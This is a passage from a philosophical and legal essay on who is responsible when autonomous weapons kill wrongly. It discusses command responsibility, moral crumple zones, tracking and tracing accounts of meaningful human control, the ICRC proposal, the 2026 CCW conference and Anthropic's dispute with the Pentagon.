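The ICRC stresses that command responsibility is not strict liability, which would apply even to a commander who had done everything right. The law requires only measures that were within the commander's power. International tribunals have also declined to treat a commander who fails to take them as though he had committed the crime himself, but they consider how serious the crimes were when they judge his failure. They have convicted commanders without requiring proof that the failure directly caused the crime. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* notes that the wording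 of Article 28 is stricter on this point.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that this tradition already answers Sparrow. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On an Army form that asked about his interests, he wrote "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman thinks Green was fully to blame, and that his superiors were also to blame for keeping a man in combat who could not or would not tell civilians from fighters. An officer who uses a weapon that cannot distinguish between them is at fault for similar reasons.

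Schieman rejects the ICRC's view that a commander's responsibility for failing to act is indirect. He thinks commanders are directly responsible for making sure their forces are able to fight lawfully, by training and equipping them and deciding who does what. Sparrow objects that it is unfair to blame commanders for a machine's choices, and Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness". That answer dismisses fairness too quickly, because moral blame ought to be fair. But his examples support the more modest claim that commanders have duties of their own before anyone fires, and that it is fair to blame them for neglecting those duties.

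Article 28 fits autonomous weapons badly. It applies when forces commit crimes, and if Miller is right that a robot can't have a guilty mind, a robot that kills prisoners may not have committed a crime. Without a subordinate's crime that the commander failed to prevent, a prosecutor would have to charge her directly for using the weapon. Most crimes in the Rome Statute require intent and knowledge, which would be hard to prove against an officer who was merely careless. A legislature could close this gap by creating an offence of recklessly using an autonomous weapon. The moral reasoning behind command responsibility applies more easily to these weapons, especially after a first mistake, because a commander who keeps using a weapon that has already bombed prisoners can't say she had no reason to expect it to happen again.

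Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest another solution. A person would take a prestigious office after agreeing to answer for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because the office-holder agreed to the terms. It would also guarantee accountability. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence is still innocent, and an officer who agreed in advance to answer for a massacre may also be innocent.

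### Sharing responsibility

Sparrow considers the responsibility of the designers, the commander and the machine separately. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that this overlooks how the chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels. Schulzke would attribute an autonomous weapon's actions to its creators and to its military and civilian superiors.

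Miller explains how a group can be responsible without being a kind of super-person. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies the man through the camera and correctly concludes that he is a terrorist, the crew's commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each of them is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. This includes the operator, even if he only pressed a button, and the analyst, even if she only looked at a screen.

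Miller's account works well for what the group intended. He defines a joint action as one in which people share a goal and know that they are pursuing it together. If the man had been a farmer mending a ditch, killing a farmer would not have been anyone's goal. Holding the crew jointly responsible for that death would require showing that they neglected a joint duty to check. Miller's account allows for this because it includes joint omissions. He also thinks that institutions can create such duties by redesigning jobs to make someone responsible for a mistake that previously fell to no one.

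Redesigning jobs seems to be the most practical reply to Sparrow, though it can only establish responsibility for future deaths. An army can decide before a mission who must test the weapon, who must confirm that no civilians are in the area and who must stop the mission if conditions change. If the weapon then kills the wrong people, investigators can check whether each person did their job. But the approach can also be abused, because when a task is divided among enough people, each person's part may be so small that no one feels the need to question the whole.

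Someone can reject Sparrow's argument and still oppose autonomous weapons. Miller, for example, thinks there is arguably no moral responsibility gap, but he would still prohibit weapons that nobody can override.

### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow also describes a case in which a person at the controls may not be responsible. A fighter pilot has seconds to interpret data from many sensors, so a computer turns the data into icons that mark each object as friend or foe. The pilot fires at an object that the computer has wrongly marked as an enemy. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible.

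If investigators do blame the pilot, he becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

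One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the flying to pilots who were used to monitoring it. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled: its wings no longer produced enough lift. Soon the nose was so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became plausible again and the warning restarted. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel that the other was pushing the opposite way. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

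American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. Some mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish objects that people in such cases blame the operator for more than the operator controlled, and overlook designers, managers and regulators who may have controlled as much or more. She doesn't claim that the operators are blameless. The Air France pilots made a serious mistake in a situation from which they could have recovered. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine was malfunctioning, and by the time the story became public, months of investigation had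 pointed to the software.

All of Elish's cases are civilian, and she studies public perceptions of blame more than court decisions. The military record is mixed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer involved in the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 although he had followed his training, so he may be an example of a moral crumple zone. But after the Uruzgan strike, official blame fell on some of the superiors of the people who fired the missiles, rather than on the people who fired them.

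Anyone who wants a person at the controls for the sake of responsibility should still worry that the operator could be blamed unfairly. A military could satisfy a rule requiring human approval by giving an operator a button and two seconds to press it. If the weapon then hit a school, she could be held accountable even though she would have had no real chance to prevent it.

### How control and responsibility come apart

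Direct control and responsibility can combine in four ways for any one person. The table gives an example of a wrongful killing for each, and "responsible" means that the person deserves blame for the killing.

| | Responsible | Not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **In direct control** | A pilot sees a man raise his hands in surrender and steers the drone into him anyway | A pilot steers a drone into a car that a normally reliable system has marked as hostile, with no reason to doubt it and no time to check |
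| **Not in direct control** | A commander sends an autonomous weapon to a village, knowing that it can't recognise surrender | A commander uses a well-tested autonomous weapon within its limits, and it kills a civilian through a fault that nobody could have foreseen |

Direct control appeals to people because they think of the pilot who kills a surrendering man. Sparrow worries about the commander whose well-tested weapon fails, and he is right to worry if nobody else was at fault either. But the table can't show how common each case is. Direct control and responsibility might usually occur together even if neither requires the other.

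The claim that control and responsibility are separable may simply mean that a person can be responsible without being in direct control. One clear case is enough to establish this, along with an explanation of why the blame is fair. An officer who orders a massacre is responsible for the killings, and a commander who sends out a weapon she knows to be unfit is responsible for the harm it does, because both made a choice they controlled and could foresee the consequences. Showing that someone is responsible for every killing by an autonomous weapon would be much harder, because it would require ruling out accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

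Someone may also be in direct control without being responsible. The case of the pilot with the mislabelled car shows that this is possible in principle. To show that it is true of a real operator, we would need evidence about what she could see, how long she had, what her training had taught her to trust, and whether she could have refused. We would also need to show that she wasn't to blame for her ignorance. The Predator pilot in Uruzgan would fail that test, because the screeners had told him about the children.

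The most troubling possibility is that everyone involved shares control of a weapon without anyone being accountable for the result. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that commanders may use machines as an excuse to give up their own responsibility for judgment. If a commander relies on the software, its designers rely on the commander, and the operator relies on both, each can blame someone else, whether or not anyone is steering the weapon.

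When nobody is punished for a harm, investigators would need to examine what each person was supposed to do, what they knew and what they could have changed before concluding that no one was responsible. They might find that everyone acted reasonably and the harm came from a combination of events that no one could have predicted, which would be a true responsibility gap. Or they might find that several people were at fault and the institution chose not to pursue them. The public record of the Kabul strike doesn't show which happened. An army can reduce true gaps by giving someone the job of preventing the next such accident, but if it has protected people who were at fault, it needs an independent investigator with the power to name them.

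## Standards of human control that do not require direct operation

Making someone responsible for preventing the next accident helps only if that person has enough control to prevent it. Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" to mean, roughly, that people, not machines, must stay in control of the use of force and responsible for it. According to Wood's *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase when he urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. In its 2013 papers, the group said little about what would make control meaningful.

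In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a definition of such control that they hoped engineers could design for. Like Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci's defense of delegation four years earlier, the definition treats control as a capacity that people can have without exercising it.

### Guidance control

The definition builds on a theory of responsibility for everyday actions that Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998. They held that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which depends on the process that led them to act. That process has to respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would have changed what the person did in a good range of circumstances. It also has to be the person's own, meaning that they see that their choices affect the world and that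 others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices.

Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go out, and still be unable to. They lack guidance control because the phobia keeps them indoors no matter how good the reason for leaving. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are the brainwasher's. However, someone who tosses a coin to settle an important question can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it and knew it was random.

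Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory from people's minds to the equipment they use. They treat a weapon, its operators, their screens and the information they use as parts of the process through which people act. On their account, human control requires the whole system to respond to the right reasons (tracking) and someone to take responsibility for what it does (tracing).

### Tracking

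The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer about to win the Wimbledon final and switches off, believing he is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the channel is showing last year's final. Federer then wins the real match. The viewer's belief was true and reasonable, but the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost, so Nozick would not call it knowledge.

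Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a soldier who uses some method to find out whether children are at a target. The method tracks the facts if two things are true of it:

- If it were the case that no children were present, the method would not indicate that children were present.
- If it were the case that children were present, the method would indicate that they were.

Both clauses concern what would happen in other circumstances as well as what did happen. A crew that fires at an empty house without looking kills no children, but it fails the second clause because it would also have fired if children had been inside.

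A high success rate can hide this kind of failure. Suppose children are present at 2 targets out of 100 and the method reports "no children" every time. It is right 98 percent of the time and meets the first clause perfectly, but it misses every child. The paper's example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but researchers discovered that it was relying on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

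Tracking also depends on what the users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always reads 10 percent too high. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told, even though the gauge itself hasn't changed. Similarly, a drone could cease to be under human control after a shift change if the new operators don't know something the previous ones did.

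Besides getting the facts right, the system has to change its behaviour with the moral reasons of the relevant people, so a weapon that detected every child and attacked anyway would fail the condition. The two philosophers illustrate this with a Goalkeeper, a ship's defensive gun, which they say misclassified an Argentine Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands war because allies used Exocets too. The history is doubtful, since the Royal Navy fitted Goalkeepers only after that war. But the example still explains the condition well, because the crew would have wanted to stop enemy missiles, and a system that recognises only the type of missile does not respond to whether an enemy fired it.

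No system will get every case right, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose. Engineers can also improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that cyclists can't enter, and a weapon that can't recognise civilians may be under control in an area with no civilians.

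### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that a system's actions be traceable to at least one person who helped design, program, deploy or operate it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly blame them for those effects.

The drunk driver is responsible because of his own earlier decision, but when complex equipment is involved, responsibility may trace back to someone else. An airline pilot should check before take-off that the collision-avoidance system will let him act as he should in an emergency, but he has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of this. If one of them did the job badly, that person may be responsible for a crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to build systems that users can check.

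Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Together they have all the understanding that the condition requires, but no single person has it, which the two philosophers consider a responsibility gap. After the deaths, an investigator might still find fault with whoever cut the training budget.

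They want tracing to work earlier than that, by ensuring that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm. Their definition is too weak for this purpose. An officer who never read the manual was still "in the position to understand" the weapon, so he meets the definition and could fairly be blamed, but he won't prevent the harm. To prevent it, a military would have to require actual understanding and test for it.

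This requires a lot of a commander. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom the paper cites, lists what a general would need to consider before deploying such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it could obey the law in that particular place, the chance of enemy tampering, the training of its operators and whether anyone could switch it off at once. Ordering a commander to take responsibility for all this doesn't give her the knowledge she needs to do it.

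### A hand-flown drone and a ship's gun

A person in the loop can fail to meet these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone may influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may have too little information, like an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Someone with plenty of power over a machine may also misjudge what it can do. In the Kabul strike, people made every decision, but their way of checking the courtyard didn't reveal the children in it.

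The clearest test is a weapon under complete direct control. Suppose an informant with a feud against the family in a farmhouse falsely reports that fighters are sleeping there. Acting on the report, the pilot of a first-person-view drone flies it through a window and kills the family. The report would have been the same if fighters had been there. Everyone involved wanted to spare families, but the family's presence made no difference to what they did. The strike was not under meaningful human control, although a person steered the drone to the last metre.

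One false report doesn't prove that the unit's method is bad. If the unit checks informants' stories against other evidence and a rare lie got through, the method may be reliable enough, and the deaths may be a terrible accident. But tracking fails if the unit routinely attacks on the word of a single informant. Direct control makes up for bad intelligence only if the pilot sees a child at the window in time to turn away.

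Suppose a warship on the open sea comes under missile attack, and the captain switches its defensive gun to automatic. Thorough tests have shown that the gun nearly always fires at incoming missiles and holds fire when an airliner or a friendly aircraft comes near. The captain has trained with it, knows where it is likely to go wrong and expects to answer for what it hits. Nobody decides on individual shots, but the gun meets the tracking condition because it does what its crew has reason to want, and the tracing condition because responsibility for its mistakes leads back to the captain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow in a note that some defence systems may be fully autonomous and still under meaningful human control.

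The result depends on how well the gun classifies what it detects. A person approved the shot that brought down the British Tornado, but the Patriot battery's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles also matched an aircraft coming in to land.

### A decision close to each attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a stricter view from Asaro and the legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell, who hold that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Mark Roorda argues instead that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch can keep enough control even if nobody is involved when the weapon attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't require someone close to the attack in time or space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough to follow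 the procedures properly.

Even the stricter view doesn't require direct control. An operator who picks out a man on a screen and launches a homing missile at him has made a near-time decision. A commander who orders the farmhouse strike ten minutes beforehand has also made one, so a near-time decision isn't enough to keep an attack under control.

Whether the rule requires direct operation depends on what "near-time" and "attack" mean. If six missiles approach a ship within half a minute and each shot at them counts as an attack, someone has to approve every shot, and the ship may sink. If the defence against the whole salvo counts as one attack, the captain made the required decision by switching the gun to automatic. But an army could use the same reasoning to call an afternoon's search of a village a single attack, and then the rule would forbid very little.

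The near-time rule is useful mainly because information goes out of date. A commander who sends a weapon to search for an hour relies on facts that may change, and somebody or something has to notice when they do. If the weapon can't recognise a man surrendering, a person has to look before it attacks. The tracking condition therefore leads to something like Asaro's rule wherever machines are bad at noticing what matters. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought machines were bad at this on ordinary battlefields, and that a weapon starting attacks there without supervision would not be under meaningful human control. In practice they disagreed with Asaro mainly about simpler settings, such as the open sea.

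Better machines would widen the disagreement between the 2018 account and Asaro. The tracking and tracing conditions would permit a weapon that reliably recognised civilians and surrender, if a suitable person were responsible for it. Asaro would still object, because he thinks nobody may delegate the decision to kill. The 2018 account does not answer that objection. It is a theory of when people control a weapon and are responsible for it, and readers who think an enemy soldier is owed a human decision will find it too permissive.

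### Objections

Under this account, a person can have meaningful control of a weapon and still use it to do evil. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon can't obey the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They accept that the weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what she wants and she understands what she is doing, so she is plainly guilty. This is a sensible result for a definition of control, because a murderer controls his knife. But a treaty requiring only meaningful human control would permit some atrocities, so it would need the ordinary laws of war beside it.

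It also makes the tracking condition harder to pin down. The definition was meant to make "meaningful" precise, but it refers to the "relevant" moral reasons, which moves much of the vagueness into that word. The two philosophers say that people have to decide case by case which reasons are relevant and whose. The commander's weapon tracks the relevant reasons if those are hers, but not if they are the lawmakers'.

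Wood raises a similar problem with the example of an office thermostat that keeps him comfortable by measuring how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, although he is expecting a colleague with a medical condition that the cold could aggravate. The thermostat does not respond to this strong moral reason not to cool the room, but Wood thinks it is still under his control and that he has simply been a thoughtless host. In his view, the tracking condition fails to distinguish having control from using it well.

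A defender could answer that the only relevant reason for a thermostat is its owner's wish to be comfortable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the standard varies with the job, so a self-driving car need not be able to follow the laws of war. But critics are suspicious of this answer because it saves the definition by adjusting what counts as relevant. For weapons, the laws of war are at least a natural place to start, because they already list many of the facts that must make a difference, such as whether a person is a civilian, wounded or surrendering.

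Wood mainly criticizes a different version of meaningful human control, which requires someone to watch the weapon or be able to intervene throughout an attack. He calls such versions "bans in disguise" because no weapon could satisfy them while operating autonomously. He thinks people can control a weapon by deciding beforehand where it may go, for how long and what it may attack, even if nobody can reach it afterwards. In his terms, a weapon that carries out its user's decisions within such limits extends the user's will. He contrasts this with people offloading their will onto a machine and letting it replace their own decision.

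Some supporters of the stricter version don't hide this. Human Rights Watch has written that a ban on fully autonomous weapons amounts to a requirement of meaningful human control. The complaint has more force against governments that endorse the phrase but disagree about whether it forbids the weapons they are buying.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers would rather drop the word "control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the word suggests a person managing a machine's every move, and that it makes little sense to build autonomous systems and then prevent them from acting autonomously. A system that depends on constant contact with its controller also fails when an enemy jams the link, and it loses the speed that made automation attractive.

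Their alternative comes from mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and what risks to accept, and leaves them to work out how. Meaningful human command would extend this to machines, which would act on their own within the commander's intent. Devitt had already introduced the term in 2023, with a proposal modelled on the instructions patients write for their doctors in case they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would set out in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations.

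Both versions fit Di Nucci's view that people can delegate a task and keep control of it. But the argument against "control" works only against a narrow meaning of the word. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had rejected such a relationship as a general requirement eight years earlier. A commander who set suitable limits on a well-understood weapon could satisfy their account without supervising it.

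Mission command also relies on qualities that machines may lack. In a table of its principles, Hepworth and colleagues mark mutual trust as not applying to machines, and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative as applying only in part. An officer who gives a lieutenant broad orders can expect him to recognise when following them would be monstrous, and can hold him to account if he follows them anyway. A commander can't expect a machine to recognise such situations unless tests show that it does, and can't hold it to account. The new name is useful if it reminds commanders that they answer for what they delegate, but it would do harm if they took it to mean that a weapon deserves the trust they give a good lieutenant.

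Hepworth and colleagues also maintain that responsibility is always present because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. The well-meaning programmers and badly trained commanders are a counterexample, since they form such a chain but none of them knows enough to be fairly held responsible.

### The American directive

The central requirement of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't use the word "control". Wood quotes some of the related provisions, which say that trained operators must readily understand the system, get clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating it. These provisions serve much the same purpose as tracing, though they don't require that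 the person who understands the weapon also expects to be held responsible for it.

The directive does not require direct control or a person's approval of each attack. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control of it. The Pentagon may field certain autonomous weapons only if senior officials approve them before development and again before use.

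The American government treats "appropriate" as a flexible word because a missile-defence battery under attack and a raid on a house call for different amounts of human judgment. That is reasonable, and the US delegation's example of an operator who approves every recommendation by reflex is a good argument for caring more about judgment than about manual control. But the word sets no minimum, so two officials could read the same requirement and reach opposite decisions about a weapon, and an outsider would find it hard to show that either had broken the rule.

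### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants limits on autonomous weapons that an outsider could check. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose behaviour and effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict. All others would face restrictions on their targets, on how long and over how wide an area they operate, and on their use near civilians. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene in time. In a separate paper (2026), the ICRC states that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

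The ICRC's position requires supervision but not direct control. It does not cover weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen, such as homing missiles and drones that fly the last stretch by themselves. The ICRC notes that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene, and that militaries mostly use them where civilians are absent, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships. Its proposal would turn much of that practice into law.

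The ICRC's reasoning is close to the tracking condition. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, so the ICRC holds that she must make sure beforehand that every strike it could carry out, at any time while it is active and anywhere it could go, would be lawful. She can do this only if there are few possibilities. The commander who expected her weapons to kill about two farmers on the ridge would not meet this requirement.

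The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Targeting people lawfully is even harder, because a fighter can surrender or be wounded within seconds. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. That is partly a prediction about machines, and engineers might one day prove it wrong. But the proposed ban on targeting people also rests on ethical grounds and on the danger that armed groups or police forces would acquire the weapons, and better target recognition wouldn't remove either concern.

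Here is how the standards apply to three attacks, including the autonomous weapon that searches a village for armed fighters:

| Standard | Drone flown by hand on a false report | Ship's gun on automatic at sea | Autonomous weapon in a village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-time decision | Met | Met only if the whole defence counts as one attack | Not met |
| Tracking and tracing | Tracking fails if the unit habitually trusts unchecked reports | Met, if the gun classifies well and the captain knows its limits | Met only if the weapon reliably recognises civilians and surrender, and someone suitable answers for it |
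| Directive 3000.09 | No bar to it | Permitted | Possible, with senior approval |
| ICRC proposal | Outside its scope | Permitted under supervision | Banned |

An attack based on the false report would meet most of these standards. The ordinary law of war still requires attackers to take precautions and verify their targets, and the family in the farmhouse depends on that law for protection far more than on any rule about autonomy.

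### The 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that has 128 member states and already prohibits blinding lasers. The group of governmental experts that drafts the texts has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Wood, it probably did so because some states found the older phrase too political.

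The working definition in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person has set the target's parameters. The definition doesn't itself prohibit these weapons, and the July 2026 draft would have prohibited them only in certain cases, such as when users can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The draft also called for human judgement and control, with specific measures that the ICRC urged governments to keep.

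In September 2026 Turkey said that the references to human judgement and control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Many militaries want such language to be read this way. Turkey added that the references create no new legal standards. A treaty could require supervision or limits on targets without requiring anyone to steer the weapon, so someone could accept Turkey's point about direct control and still reject its claim about legal standards.

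The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. The legal news service Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia said existing law was sufficient.

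Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back during the final night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold clearly wants a treaty and was describing a closed meeting, but the resulting mandate supports the outline of the account.

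The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. This is a small advance on the previous mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it and again called for binding rules. The conference did not settle how much control people must keep, and none of the main proposals before it would have required someone to operate each weapon directly.

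### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When no treaty sets limits, a company that supplies a military can try to set them itself. Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

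The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

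Anthropic's request was not a demand for direct control. A missile that homes in on a target someone has chosen is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions. The request also concerned only Anthropic's own product, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This raises the question of whose reasons a system should follow, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open. They allow that the designers' reasons can count as well as the commander's. A supplier that can restrict its model after delivery might prevent an unlawful attack, but it might also interrupt a lawful one, which an army has good reason to worry about. If the army removes the supplier's influence, however, it takes on more of the responsibility. If a weapon built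 on the model then killed the wrong people, it would be hard to trace the deaths to the supplier, unless the supplier had hidden the model's limitations.
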